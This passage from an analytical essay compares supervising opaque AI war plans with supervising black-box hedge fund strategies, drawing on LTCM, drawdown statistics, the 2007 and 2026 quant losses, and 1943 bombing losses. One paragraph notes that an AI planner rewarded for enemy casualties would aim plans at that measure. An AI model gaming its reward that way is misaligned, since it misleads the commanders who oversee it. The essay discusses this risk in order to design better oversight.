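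A two-quarter delay in data can mislead supervisors about current leverage. According to 樊 (2026), in the Yicai article *美联储重磅报告*, the Federal Reserve reported in mid-November 2026 that hedge fund leverage was the highest since the data began in 2013 and concentrated in a small number of funds. Ten days later, Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund leverage hits five-year low amid AI selloff* described funds cutting their borrowing as share prices fell. The two articles may measure leverage differently, or both could be right about different dates.

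Peck (2026), in *IMF paper warns of hedge fund risks*, reports that hedge funds hold nearly $13 trillion of assets, $7.7 trillion of it borrowed. That implies average leverage of about 2.6, which is not alarming by LTCM's standards. Trouble is more likely to start in a few large funds, or in bets that many funds share. The International Monetary Fund found that hedge funds increasingly own the same shares, and Hedgeweek's *Multistrategy hedge funds face rising risks from leverage and crowded trades* describes similar overlaps among large multistrategy funds. Limits on each fund would not catch a bet that all of them had made.

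The hedge fund Situational Awareness nearly repeated LTCM's story in July 2026. It had borrowed heavily to buy AI shares, and when their prices fell, its lenders demanded more collateral and it had to sell. LTCM's lenders had also hoped for a buyer. This time a rival, Citadel, bought much of the portfolio at a discount, and no wider crisis followed.

### Capping a plan nobody understands

If an AI system proposes a northern offensive and the commander cannot follow its reasoning, the commander can still limit the offensive by authorising only two of ten brigades, forbidding them to cross a certain river, releasing 200 long-range missiles and letting the authority lapse after 72 hours. Staff can check these limits with a list, a map and a clock. The time limit works like an overnight loan, which the lender can end by not renewing it. These limits apply to what the plan uses, so they hold whatever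 its reasoning is.

Caps on troops and munitions are less reliable as limits on what the commander could lose. Someone who invests $10 million in a hedge fund as a limited partner can lose no more than $10 million. A commander who sends two brigades can lose more than two brigades, because the enemy may attack through the gap they left or bomb a city in reply. Counting munitions, like using a simple leverage ratio, also ignores differences in risk, so a missile fired at an empty depot counts the same as one fired at a nuclear power's command bunker. A cap on numbers therefore also needs a list of forbidden targets and areas, drawn up by people who have thought about how the enemy might respond.

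A limit on forces should also account for the reserves behind them, which serve much the same purpose as a fund's capital. If a plan commits six brigades and four are in reserve, the commander can survive a bad surprise. If headquarters then sends three of the four to another front, the plan becomes much more dangerous, although its orders haven't changed. LTCM's risk rose in the same way when it returned $2.7 billion to investors and kept its positions. A sensible rule would cap the ratio of committed forces to reserves and require new approval whenever the reserves shrink.

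### Releasing forces in stages

An investor who is unsure about a strategy can begin with $10 million and add the other $90 million over two years, so that less money is at risk in the meantime. Two years is too short to prove skill, as the earlier arithmetic on track records showed, but it is often long enough to reveal cruder problems, such as faulty software, missing assets or trades that do not match what the manager promised.

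Commanders could release forces in the same way. An air campaign with thousands of targets could begin with 100, and analysts would then check whether those sites were what the plan had assumed. They might find a simple but deadly error, such as an out-of-date map. Staging should work for supply convoys, patrols and slow advances with safe places to pause. Early success is weaker evidence than in finance, though, because the enemy may be learning how the plan works or deliberately letting the first units through.

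The size of the stake can also change the result. LTCM could have sold its positions much more easily if the fund had been a hundredth as large, so a small trial would not have revealed the danger. A larger stake usually makes a trading strategy less profitable, because big orders push prices against the buyer, whereas a military plan may succeed only with a larger force.

A simple model of combat by the English engineer Frederick Lanchester shows why. It assumes that every tank can fire at every enemy tank, that both sides are equally effective and that they fight until one side is destroyed. The winner is left with √(A² − B²) tanks, where A is the larger force and B the smaller. If 1,000 tanks attack 800, they win and 600 survive. If a cautious commander instead sends them 500 at a time, both halves are destroyed, the first leaving the enemy with about 624 tanks and the second leaving it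 with about 374.

The result depends on the assumption about concentrated fire. If the tanks fought one-to-one duels instead, the attackers would end with 200 tanks whether or not they attacked in stages. Real battles fall somewhere between the two. So before imposing stages on an opaque plan, the staff should test in a simulator how much worse it would do with half the force.

Amphibious landings are close to the extreme case of a plan that can't be tried at small scale. In 1943 Allied planners, short of landing craft, designed an invasion of Normandy with three divisions coming ashore. Eisenhower and Montgomery thought this too weak, and in June 1944 five divisions landed from the sea and three from the air. A trial landing by one division would probably have lost the division and shown the Germans where to expect the rest. The commander therefore has to choose between full commitment and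 none. If such a plan is also opaque, a cap gives little protection short of refusing the plan, and the commander has to rely almost entirely on checks made beforehand.

### Several commands, one gamble

Military commands can repeat the lenders' mistake. Suppose an air command approves a plan that uses 40% of its tanker aircraft, an army command approves one that uses two brigades, and a naval command approves one that moves a carrier group. Each command stays within its own limit, but all three plans may depend on the enemy keeping its missile forces in the south. If each plan has a 10% chance of failing and the causes are independent, all three will fail together one time in 1,000. If they all fail whenever that one assumption is wrong, the chance is one in ten. The danger grows if the same AI system wrote all three plans, since it may have made the same mistake in each.

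A military headquarters should find it easier to add up its commands' commitments than LTCM's lenders found it to add up the fund's. The lenders were competitors and did not want to show one another their books, whereas commands in one military have a common superior who can require them to report. Headquarters can also apply the principle behind margin by making every plan draw on a single pool of tankers, ammunition or reserve brigades. The commands would then run out of the shared resource before they could take on too much in total. Both measures are harder in a coalition, because allies often hide plans from one another and keep their own reserves.

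But a count of tankers and brigades would not reveal that the three plans share an assumption. If nobody can follow the reasoning behind the plans, staff have to find the shared assumption by experiment. They can tell the planning system that the enemy's missiles have moved north, generate all three plans again and see which ones change. They can also run the original plans in a simulator with the missiles in the new place and see which ones fail together. Both tests work only for assumptions that somebody thinks to vary. LTCM and its lenders had risk models but failed to test them against a month in which nearly every market moved the same way.

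## Setting the loss at which a trading strategy is stopped

A cap on the stake limits a strategy's total loss, but the supervisor has to decide whether to let the strategy continue long before it loses that much. Sound and failed strategies can both lose money for months at a time. Stopping a sound strategy because of bad luck is a false stop, and letting a failed one run because its losses look like bad luck is a missed stop. The usual way to choose a drawdown limit is to calculate the largest loss that luck alone could plausibly cause and set the limit there.

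### How deep and how long bad luck can run

Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2017), of the French quantitative firm Capital Fund Management, worked out such limits in *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?* They treat a strategy's profit as a random walk with drift, which means it grows at a steady average rate plus a random daily gain or loss unrelated to the previous day's. Measuring profit in units of yearly volatility makes the drift equal to the Sharpe ratio (SR), so one number describes the strategy.

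Over t years, drift adds SR × t, while luck typically adds or subtracts √t. Luck has the larger effect until 1/SR² years have passed, when both amount to 1/SR, and drift has the larger effect after that. Drawdowns scale in the same way, so a strategy with half the Sharpe ratio has drawdowns about twice as deep and four times as long.

Setting a limit on depth requires the odds of a drawdown of a given size. Today's drawdown is the largest loss over any period that ends today. Reversing the order of independent days doesn't change the odds, so over a long record this loss has the same odds as the largest loss a new strategy will ever show below its starting value. To fall 20%, a new strategy must first fall 10% and then another 10%. Because the days are independent, the second fall is as likely as the first, so the chance of losing 20% is the square of the chance of losing 10%.

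The chance that a sound strategy is at least a given depth below its peak on a given day shrinks exponentially with that depth. For a random walk with drift, it equals e^(−2 × SR × d), where SR is the Sharpe ratio and d is the depth in units of yearly volatility. With a Sharpe ratio of 1 and a volatility of 10%, the chance is 13.5% for a depth of 10% and 1.8% for a depth of 20%. It is one in twenty when d = 1.50/SR.

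A longer calculation of the same kind gives the limit on length. The time since the last peak has a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding 2.14/SR² years. Rej and colleagues obtained both limits from exact formulas for a ten-year record. The simple rules fit those formulas well except at low Sharpe ratios, where ten years is too short to contain the longest drawdowns. For a strategy with 10% volatility, the one-in-twenty limits are:

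| Sharpe ratio | Depth of drawdown | Time since last peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | just under 30% | about 7 years |
| 1 | 15% | 2.1 years |
| 2 | 7.5% | about 6 months |

The $100 million fund described earlier has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. It could fall almost $30 million below its peak, or go seven years without reaching a new one, and still be as good as its manager promised. Few investors would wait that long. Rej and colleagues think managers and investors underestimate how bad a normal drawdown can be.

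The lower the ratio a manager promises, the looser the limit. A manager who promises a ratio of 2 should be stopped after losing 7.5%, while one who promises 0.5 can lose 30%. The limit tests only whether the losses are consistent with the promised ratio, and an investor may refuse to bear losses that are. The supervisor also has to write down the promised ratio at the start. Otherwise a manager who is down 20% can claim that the expected ratio was always 0.7, which would put the loss within the limit.

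### What a breach can mean

Rej and colleagues give three possible explanations for a strategy crossing either limit. It may have been unlucky, as one sound strategy in twenty would be. Its true Sharpe ratio may be lower than the supervisor believed. Or the random walk may be a poor model of its returns, because large losses are more common than on a bell curve, volatility changes over time, or losing days tend to follow one another. They concede that their test cannot distinguish bad luck from an overrated strategy, but they would still use it because they think it is better to err on the side of caution.

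A supervisor who suspects a strategy is overrated can use the formula in reverse to find the highest Sharpe ratio that keeps the current loss within the limit. For a strategy with 10% volatility that is down 20%, that ratio is 1.50 × 10 / 20 = 0.75. The supervisor can then consider whether a strategy with a ratio of 0.75 is still worth funding.

The speed of a loss helps to identify a bad model. At a Sharpe ratio of 1.6 and a volatility of 10%, the depth limit is about 9.5%, and Rej and colleagues calculate that a drawdown that deep very rarely takes less than about two months to develop. If such a fund loses 9.5% in a week, something has happened that the random-walk model doesn't account for.

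### Limits for a supervisor who looks every day

The one-in-twenty chance applies to a single day chosen in advance. A supervisor who checks every evening gives a sound strategy hundreds of chances a year to cross the line, so the relevant figure is the deepest drawdown over the whole period. *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion* (Landolfi, 2026) estimates this figure by simulating thousands of strategies with known Sharpe ratios. The table below converts the results to a volatility of 10%. The first figure in each cell is the drawdown that half of sound strategies exceed, and the second is the drawdown that one in ten exceeds.

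| Sharpe ratio | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.0% / 15.7% | 12.3% / 21.1% | 14.5% / 24.5% | 17.8% / 29.6% |
| 1.0 | 7.7% / 13.2% | 10.1% / 16.8% | 11.6% / 18.9% | 13.7% / 21.6% |
| 1.5 | 6.8% / 11.3% | 8.6% / 13.9% | 9.7% / 15.1% | 11.2% / 17.0% |
| 2.0 | 6.0% / 9.7% | 7.5% / 11.5% | 8.4% / 12.6% | 9.6% / 14.0% |

Checking losses daily stops many more sound strategies. For strategies with a Sharpe ratio of 2, the one-in-twenty limit is 7.5%. That is also their median largest loss over two years, so a supervisor who enforced the limit every day would stop about half of these sound strategies in that time. With daily checking, the one-in-ten limit over two years is 11.5%.

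Landolfi advises treating losses below the median as normal, and losses beyond the one-in-ten figure as a reason to lower the assumed Sharpe ratio or cut the strategy. An unusually long wait for a new peak strengthens the case for doing so. Over three years, the longest wait between peaks is typically about 10 months for a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1, but one in ten such strategies waits 1.8 years or more.

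Losses are smaller when measured from the original investment than from a peak. Over five years, the typical strategy with a ratio of 1 falls at most 3.1% below its starting value and 13.7% below an earlier peak, because it has usually earned enough before the larger fall to absorb it. Someone who invested at that peak would lose the full 13.7%.

### When returns do not follow a bell curve

Landolfi also simulated strategies with the same Sharpe ratio of 1 and the same volatility but different patterns of returns. One type made frequent small gains and occasional large losses, with the bad days clustered together, like a fund that sells insurance against market falls. At 10% volatility, its one-in-ten drawdown over three years was 24.8%, against 18.8% for the random walk. Its median drawdown was slightly smaller than the random walk's, so in most cases it would have looked safer. At a Sharpe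 ratio of 2, the gap between the one-in-ten drawdowns was wider, at 22.1% against 12.8%.

Strategies that follow price trends had the opposite pattern, with many small losses and a few large gains. Their drawdowns were only about 5% deeper than the random walk's but lasted about 8% longer. Market-neutral strategies, which balance shares they own against shares they have borrowed and sold, stayed within about 7% of the random walk on every measure. Landolfi chose these patterns to represent typical styles and did not fit them to particular funds, so the direction of each difference from the random walk is more reliable than its size.

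Not knowing the true Sharpe ratio mattered about as much. A ratio of 1 measured over three years has a standard error of about 0.7, so the true ratio could easily be 0.3 or 1.7. Allowing for that uncertainty made the one-in-ten drawdown 23% deeper and the one-in-ten loss below the starting value 48% deeper.

The largest errors came from returns that persist, so that a bad month makes another bad month more likely. Supervisors usually estimate yearly volatility by multiplying daily volatility by the square root of the number of trading days, which is correct only if the days are independent. In Landolfi's simulations, mild persistence doubled the one-in-ten drawdown over three years and stronger persistence quadrupled it. Nearly all of the increase came from longer-term volatility that this method underestimates. A supervisor with enough history can avoid much of the error by measuring volatility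 over months or years.

None of these corrections requires any knowledge of the strategy. Landolfi recommends cutting a fund's actual daily returns into blocks, joining randomly chosen blocks into thousands of artificial histories, and measuring how deep the drawdowns get. The blocks preserve runs of bad days, but they cannot contain a disaster that has not yet happened. A mathematical model fitted to the returns can produce such disasters, but they may be the wrong ones. If the two methods give very different limits, the supervisor should not rely heavily on either.

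### The price of false stops and missed stops

Suppose an investor divides $100 million equally among 20 sound strategies, each with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and a volatility of 10%, and stops any that falls 18.9% from its peak within three years. Each strategy has a one-in-ten chance of falling that far, so about 2 of the 20 will be stopped through bad luck. Each began with $5 million and could expect to earn 10% a year above the risk-free rate, so by stopping two the investor gives up about $1 million a year in expected returns. If the investor can move the money into equally good strategies, the only loss is the cost of exiting.

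Now suppose all 20 strategies are worthless, with a true Sharpe ratio of 0. In the random-walk model, about 11 of them will hit the limit within three years. A limit loose enough to leave nine in ten sound strategies running therefore also leaves almost half of the worthless ones running.

If the limit stays in place until the strategy hits it, the same model gives the average time before a stop:

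| Drawdown limit | Sound strategy (Sharpe ratio 1) | Worthless strategy (Sharpe ratio 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 years | 1 year |
| 15% | 8 years | 2.25 years |
| 20% | 25 years | 4 years |

Widening the loss limit from 10% to 20% lets a sound strategy run 11 times as long before it is stopped and a worthless one 4 times as long, so the wider limit distinguishes them better. But the investor loses 20% instead of 10% on each worthless strategy, and waits four years for it to be stopped. A strategy that has started losing steadily, with a Sharpe ratio of −1, is easier to catch and hits the 15% limit after about a year.

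Cutting the stake by degrees softens both mistakes. A supervisor might halve it at a drawdown of 10% and close the strategy at 20%.

### The test applied to Long-Term Capital Management

The collapse of LTCM shows what such a limit could have done. If the fund's volatility was 20%, well above the 13% implied by its partners' comparison with the S&P 500, the one-in-twenty limit would have been a loss of 15% with a Sharpe ratio of 2, or 30% with a Sharpe ratio of 1.

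According to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, the fund had lost about 15% of its January capital by 31 July 1998, so it reached the tighter limit more than two weeks before Russia's default. It passed the looser limit during August, and by the end of that month it had lost more than half of its January capital.

The July signal was useful but weak. In Landolfi's table, about half of sound strategies with a Sharpe ratio of 2 would cross that limit within two years. Acting on the signal would also have been expensive. Selling the fund's $125 billion of assets at prices 1% lower would have cost $1.25 billion, or 30% of its remaining capital, so a stop at 15% could easily have become a loss of 40%.

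The August loss was a much stronger signal because it happened so fast. Even at 20% volatility, it was more than seven times the typical monthly swing, which points to a faulty model of the risks rather than to bad luck or an overrated Sharpe ratio. But by then LTCM was struggling to sell. For a fund with so much debt and such large positions, a supervisor would have to set the limit well below the loss investors could bear, to leave room for the cost of selling.

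### August 2007, when stopping was the mistake

In the second week of August 2007, many quantitative funds that traded shares suffered the worst losses in their history. The funds would not disclose their trades, so *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) simulated a simple strategy as a stand-in for theirs. Each day the strategy bought the American shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short (borrowed and sold) an equal value of those that had done better.

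The stand-in lost 1.16% on Tuesday 7 August, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday. Its typical daily swing in 2006 was 0.52%, so the three-day loss was 7.6 times its typical swing over three days. On Friday it gained 5.92%, so an investor who held on all week would have recovered most of the loss.

The rule of Rej and colleagues would have stopped it. The stand-in's volatility in 2006 was about 8.2% a year, and its Sharpe ratio, ignoring trading costs, was 4.47. The depth limit was therefore about 2.8%, and the strategy had crossed it by Wednesday evening. Starting with $100 million on Monday evening, the investor would have had the following on Friday evening:

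| Decision | No extra borrowing | Positions four times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Hold throughout | $98.8 million | $92.6 million |
| Stop on Wednesday evening | $96.0 million | $84.6 million |
| Stop on Thursday evening | $93.3 million | $74.9 million |

Khandani and Lo say that some funds at the time may have held positions four times as large. Many of the real funds cut their positions during the three days of losses and so missed part of Friday's recovery. The following week, newspapers reported that some of the industry's most consistently profitable funds had lost between 5% and 30% for the month.

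The stopping rules probably helped to cause the losses. Khandani and Lo tentatively suggest that one or more large portfolios had to sell in a hurry, perhaps because their owners needed cash to cover losses on mortgage investments. The selling pushed prices against every fund with similar positions. Some of those funds hit their own loss limits and sold too, which pushed prices further. In a follow-up based on transactions data, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) also blamed firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell but had temporarily withdrawn. A loss limit that is sensible for one fund can therefore be dangerous when many funds have the same one.

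A supervisor with no access to a fund's logic could still have noticed that share and bond indices moved little on Tuesday and Wednesday, while losses were concentrated in one kind of fund. When similar strategies all lose heavily in a quiet market, forced selling is a likelier cause than the simultaneous failure of every program. Prices often recover after forced selling, but a fund with large debts may not last until they do. Nobody on Thursday evening knew that the selling was almost over.

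The same simulation shows a slow decline that a drawdown limit would probably have missed. The stand-in earned an average of 1.38% a day before trading costs in 1995, 0.44% in 2000 and 0.13% in 2007. Competition was reducing the strategy's returns, but it remained profitable every year. Managers could keep up their returns by borrowing more, which made the eventual crash worse. To catch this kind of decline, a supervisor has to compare each year's average return per dollar of positions with that of earlier years.

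### What research finds about stop-loss rules

Stop-loss rules apply the same idea automatically, often to single positions, and most also state when to buy back in. Whether such a rule helps depends on what tends to happen after a loss, and Kaminski and Lo (2014) worked out the conditions mathematically. If returns are a random walk with a positive drift, stopping lowers the average return, because the investor gives up the drift and pays trading costs. If losses tend to reverse, as they did in August 2007, stopping lowers the average return further. If losses tend to continue, stopping can raise it.

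Let φ be the fraction of one day's unusual gain or loss that carries over, on average, to the next day. *Stop the Losses!* (Jeon and Masturzo, 2025) explains that stopping a strategy raises its average return only if φ is at least as large as the strategy's daily Sharpe ratio. For a fund with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1, the daily ratio is about 0.063. Stopping can therefore raise this fund's average return only if, after a day 1% worse than usual, its expected return the next day is at least 0.063% lower than usual. A supervisor can estimate φ from daily returns without understanding the strategy, but the estimate is rough. Its standard error is about 0.063 after a year, as large as the threshold in this example, and about 0.02 after ten years.

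Jeon and Masturzo, of the investment firm Research Affiliates, then tried stop-losses on two simple strategies that traded 71 futures and currency contracts. One strategy held 12 groups of positions and had a Sharpe ratio of 0.93 over a 25-year backtest. They stopped each group when it fell by between 0.1 and 0.5 times its volatility, and restarted it after it began to recover. No version of the rule improved returns or the Sharpe ratio after trading costs. With the tightest stops and complete exits, the strategy traded so often that its Sharpe ratio became negative. Looser stops that sold only half of a position cost very little and reduced the worst drawdown.

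The results also varied between crises. Stops would have helped both strategies in the crash of March 2020. In April 2025, share prices plunged over American tariffs and then rebounded. Stops would have left the second strategy, which followed price trends, about even, because it would have missed much of the recovery.

These results are less discouraging for supervisors than they look, because Jeon and Masturzo tested very tight stops on strategies that had made money over the whole period. At a volatility of 10%, their stops acted on losses of 1% to 5%, whereas the limits of Rej and colleagues would allow 15% for a Sharpe ratio of 1. A drawdown limit on a black box is partly protection against the strategy having failed for good. A backtest of successful strategies includes the returns lost through unnecessary stops, but few cases in which stopping prevented larger losses.

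### The losses of October 2026

Investors in quantitative funds faced this decision again in October 2026. As investors lost confidence in AI companies, systematic funds lost 3.6% on average and funds run by human share-pickers lost 3.5%, according to Goldman Sachs data in Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses*. Both groups had not lost more than 3% in the same month since the bank's records began in 2016. Market-neutral funds, which are supposed to make money whatever the market does, lost 2.48%, their worst October on record, while the S&P 500 fell 0.87%. Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October* attributes the losses partly to funds abandoning the same crowded positions.

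A fund with 10% volatility and a Sharpe ratio of 1 should lose 3.6% or more in a month about once every year and a half, and a 3.6% loss is well within its 15% limit. The same loss would breach the 3% limit of a market-neutral fund that promised 4% volatility and a Sharpe ratio of 2.

Hedgeweek's *China quant hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October tech rout* (2026) reports that Chinese quantitative funds tracking the CSI 1000, an index of smaller companies, lost 16.7% in October. Most of that loss came from the market, because such funds are meant to hold roughly the shares in an index and do a little better than it. Across the six types of fund in the report, the worst shortfall against an index was 4.4 percentage points. Funds linked to another index, the CSI 2000, were still 18.5 points ahead of it for the year. A supervisor who applied a drawdown limit to the total loss would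 have stopped many of these programs because of a market fall they were never meant to protect against.

Other evidence suggests that quantitative methods held up fairly well. Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*, which draws on Bloomberg, reports that many quantitative funds lost only about 1%. This figure probably differs from Goldman's because it covers a different set of funds. One of Renaissance's funds for outside investors gained 6%. These varied results make it hard to blame October's losses on a general failure of computer-run trading.

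Some investors and managers stopped anyway. Millennium, a large hedge fund firm, is withdrawing more than $1.5 billion from two outside managers after losses at both, according to Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* (2026). Walleye Capital is returning part of its investors' money after its worst month since March 2020. Those who stayed in had to decide again whether to stay in November, when hedge funds worldwide lost more than 3% in one week, as Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff* reports.

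Automatic rules have added to the selling, as they did in 2007. Volatility-control funds, which must hold fewer shares when prices swing more widely, sold about $400 billion of shares between mid-October and late November. Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility* points out that these funds could buy again if markets calm down, which would help prices recover. Investors who had withdrawn by then would miss the gain, and they might never learn whether they had made a false stop, because managers have little reason to send results to former clients.

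## Setting a loss limit in war

A drawdown limit depends on market prices, and an unfinished offensive has no market price. On the fifth day, a commander knows roughly how many vehicles the force has lost and how far it has advanced, but no price combines the two into one figure, and the enemy hides its own losses. Without such a figure, there is no peak from which to measure a drawdown, so the supervisor has to count something else, which is much easier for some kinds of fighting than for others.

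### Bombers over Germany

The American daylight bombing of Germany in 1943 is probably the closest military match to a trading strategy. The Eighth Air Force sent hundreds of similar aircraft on similar missions and could count how many came back. A crew went home after 25 missions. If the force loses a share p of its bombers on each mission, and the outcomes are independent, a crew's chance of completing all 25 is (1 − p)²⁵.

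| Bombers lost per mission | Crews that finish 25 missions |
|---|---|
| 4% | 36% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 10% | 7% |
| 20% | 0.4% |

The formula fits the record fairly well. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Bigger Raids, Bigger Losses and Crisis*, only about 25% of the Eighth's bomber crewmen completed their tours in 1943, and the rest were killed, captured or severely wounded. That implies an average loss of 5.4% per mission. Grabow's *Schweinfurt Raids and the Pause in Daylight Strategic Bombing* (2008) reports that by autumn the crews put their own chances of finishing at 7%, which implies a loss of about 10% per mission.

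Commanders had a forecast to compare with these losses. In October 1942 General Ira Eaker, who led the American bombers in England, wrote that his senior officers were convinced 300 bombers could attack any target in Germany and lose less than 4%. They believed heavily armed bombers in large formations could defend themselves. Escort fighters could not yet fly far enough to accompany the bombers all the way.

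On 14 October 1943 the U.S. Eighth Air Force sent 291 bombers to the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt, deep inside Germany. The escorts turned back near Aachen, and German fighters attacked the bombers from there to the target and back to the Channel coast. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the American official history, lists 60 bombers lost (21%), 17 with major damage and 121 with lesser damage, which leaves at most 93 undamaged. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Black Thursday* gives the same figures and counts the 17 as crashed in England or scrapped. The Eighth made no more deep raids into Germany in clear weather that year.

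### Whether one raid was enough evidence

If the 4% forecast had been right and each bomber's fate had been independent of the others', the Eighth should have lost about 12 aircraft at Schweinfurt, give or take 3 or 4. The chance of losing 60 or more would have been less than one in a billion trillion. On that reasoning, a single raid was ample evidence against the forecast, because each of the 291 bombers counted as a separate trial.

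But the losses were not independent. German fighters concentrated on one formation at a time, broke it up with rockets and then shot down the stragglers. Over Münster on 10 October they shot down 29 of the 119 bombers in the leading force, including all 12 from one group, but only 1 of the 117 in the second force. At Schweinfurt, one wing of 49 bombers suffered 29 of the 60 losses. As an extreme case, suppose that bombers fly in groups of 12 and each group either returns intact or is lost entirely. The Schweinfurt raid then counts as about 24 trials with 5 failures. At a true loss rate of 4%, the chance of 5 or more failures is still only about 1 in 400.

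The evidence is much weaker if something affected the whole raid at once. Bad weather kept the bombers from meeting the fighters that should have covered their return, and some Americans suspected that the Germans had advance warning. If factors like these determine losses, the Schweinfurt raid counts as one trial rather than one per bomber. A force that loses 4% on average could lose 21% on almost one raid in five if it lost nothing on the others.

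A supervisor who fears this can treat each raid as a single trial, divide its loss rate by the forecast 4%, and multiply the results together as the raids go on. If the expected loss on every raid is 4% or less, this running score averages no more than 1, so it has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. This test makes no assumption about how losses cluster within a raid, and it rests on the same principle as the earlier test for faked investment returns. The table applies it to six large raids that flew at least part of the way unescorted, using figures from the official history, Grabow and *Attrition over the Reich*, a history of the air war from September 1943 to March 1944.

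| Raid in 1943 | Bombers | Lost | Loss rate | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 August, Schweinfurt and Regensburg | 376 | 60 | 16.0% | 4 |
| 6 September, Stuttgart | 338 | 45 | 13.3% | 13 |
| 8 October, Bremen and Vegesack | 399 | 30 | 7.5% | 25 |
| 9 October, Baltic coast | 378 | 28 | 7.4% | 46 |
| 10 October, Münster | 236 | 30 | 12.7% | 147 |
| 14 October, Schweinfurt | 291 | 60 | 20.6% | 757 |

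The score passed 20 on 8 October, six days before the worst raid. A supervisor would have to include every raid of this kind, because leaving out the good days could make any plan look bad. A raid that lost exactly 4%, though, would leave the score unchanged. So one raid was enough if its losses came group by group, and the earlier raids remove most of the remaining doubt.

The Eighth's leaders instead explained away the losses of the August raid by pointing to the damage on the ground, the number of German fighters claimed, and the weather, which had stopped them from sending 300 bombers as one force. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* gives 300 as the minimum that planners thought could operate economically against German fighters. The Bremen raid weakens the weather excuse, because 399 bombers set out and the loss was still almost twice the forecast. According to Grabow, the mood after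 the October raid was much the same until the monthly statistics showed that unescorted bombers had suffered seven times the losses of escorted ones.

No one had announced a loss rate at which the raids would stop. Two days after the August raid, the N.Z. Press Association's *Rising Air Losses* quoted an air force spokesman in Washington as saying that losses did not approach the rate at which raids "cease to be profitable". The spokesman evidently had some limit in mind, but outsiders could not tell when the Eighth Air Force had crossed it.

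The eventual halt was well designed, whatever the reasoning behind it. The Eighth gave up only one kind of mission and continued to bomb targets closer to England. It also had a clear condition for resuming, which was having escort fighters with enough range. Stopping did little immediate harm, because the surviving bombers were already back at their bases. But the bombers stayed away from Schweinfurt for four months, and the Germans used the time to reorganise their bearing industry so thoroughly that further raids could no longer cripple it.

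### What the loss rate left out

Even in this favourable case, the Eighth could measure its own losses but had no reliable measure of what the campaign was achieving. American crews claimed 186 German fighters on 14 October, while German records show 38 destroyed in combat. For the August raid, they claimed 320 and German records show 27. Several gunners often fired at the same fighter, and each could honestly believe he had shot it down.

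*The Army Air Forces in World War II* shows that the number of single-engine German fighters in the west had grown from about 590 in the middle of 1943 to more than 700 by the second Schweinfurt raid. On the day of the raid, General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, cabled Eaker that the German air force seemed to be on the verge of collapse. Eaker replied by comparing the battle to the last struggle of a dying monster. German factories were building 851 single-engine fighters a month in the second half of 1943, but Allied intelligence thought they were building 645.

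An accurate count would have been hard to interpret too. Germany lost 284 fighters in the west in October, about 17% of its fighter force, according to *Attrition over the Reich*. Its factories and repair depots turned out 1,181 in the same month. Germany was also losing experienced pilots, who were harder to replace, so someone counting only aircraft would have wrongly concluded that the Americans were getting nowhere. Both air forces were close to breaking down as fighting units, and the Americans had far more aircraft and crews on the way. A supervisor who looked only at the bombers' losses would have thought the campaign was a clear defeat.

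### Body counts and the choice of measure

In *Strategic assessment in war*, Gartner (1997) argues that military and civilian leaders judge a strategy by a few quantitative measures, which he calls "dominant" indicators. Leaders in different parts of a government follow different indicators, so he expects some of them to disagree about whether the same strategy is working. His cases include Britain's adoption of convoys in the First World War and the American decision to scale back in Vietnam after the Tet Offensive of 1968.

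Events in the autumn of 1943 support this argument. Arnold thought victory was close because of claims of German fighters destroyed, while the crews concluded from the loss rate that they had a 7% chance of going home. Arnold also told reporters that "we have got Schweinfurt", but a month later British industrial analysts wrote that the factories were ready for another attack.

Gartner's theory also predicts that leaders respond more to how quickly an indicator is getting worse than to how bad it is. If so, they may tolerate heavy but steady losses for a long time. A limit fixed in advance is useful partly because it also applies to how heavy the losses are.

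In Vietnam, American commanders followed a strategy of attrition, which meant killing enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. There was no front line whose movement could show who was winning, so they counted bodies. *Are We Winning Yet?*, in War on the Rocks, repeats the standard objection that collecting such figures creates perverse incentives. An officer whose career depends on the body count has reason to inflate it, or to count dead civilians as soldiers. Another War on the Rocks article disputes the usual criticisms, arguing that neither the inaccuracy of the count nor the choice of what to count explains the failure, and that any measure of progress in war has unavoidable limits.

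The German fighter figures give some support to that more pessimistic view. Even a perfect count of enemy losses is of little use without the rate of replacement, which is usually secret. An army that kills 8,000 enemy soldiers a month does not shrink the enemy's force if the enemy recruits 10,000. But incentives also matter, and they would matter more with an AI system. If its developers reward it for enemy losses, it will produce plans that inflict them, whether or not those losses help to win the war. A supervisor should therefore rely mainly on figures that the planning system neither supplies nor aims at and that friendly forces can check, such as their own losses, their remaining fuel and the places their troops have reached.

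### A single offensive

Setting a loss limit is much harder for a single large ground offensive than for the bombing of Germany. The offensive has no earlier trials to compare it with, and each day's fighting changes the conditions for the next. A raid that goes badly leaves the next raid's chances much as they were, but the first days of an offensive may use up the attackers' best units or open a gap for the rest to pass through.

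Heavy early losses don't reliably show that an offensive is failing. Troops who attack a fortified line often suffer most while clearing mines under fire, and much less once they are through. Suppose 600 armoured vehicles attack towards a port, and the staff give the offensive a 60% chance of success. They believe that half of successful offensives of this kind lose 100 vehicles in the first three days, and that 80% of failed ones do. The probability of losing 100 vehicles and succeeding is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the probability of losing 100 and failing is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If the force does lose 100, the chance of success falls only to 0.30 / 0.62, or about 48%.

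A limit of 100 vehicles would thus stop half of the offensives that were going to succeed. A much looser limit might be reached only after the damage was done. Stopping can also endanger troops who are halfway across a river, though it doesn't endanger bombers parked on an English airfield. But if the staff set no limit, a commander can defend any loss as necessary for the coming breakthrough, as British generals did at Passchendaele in 1917.

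### Holding a plan to its own forecast

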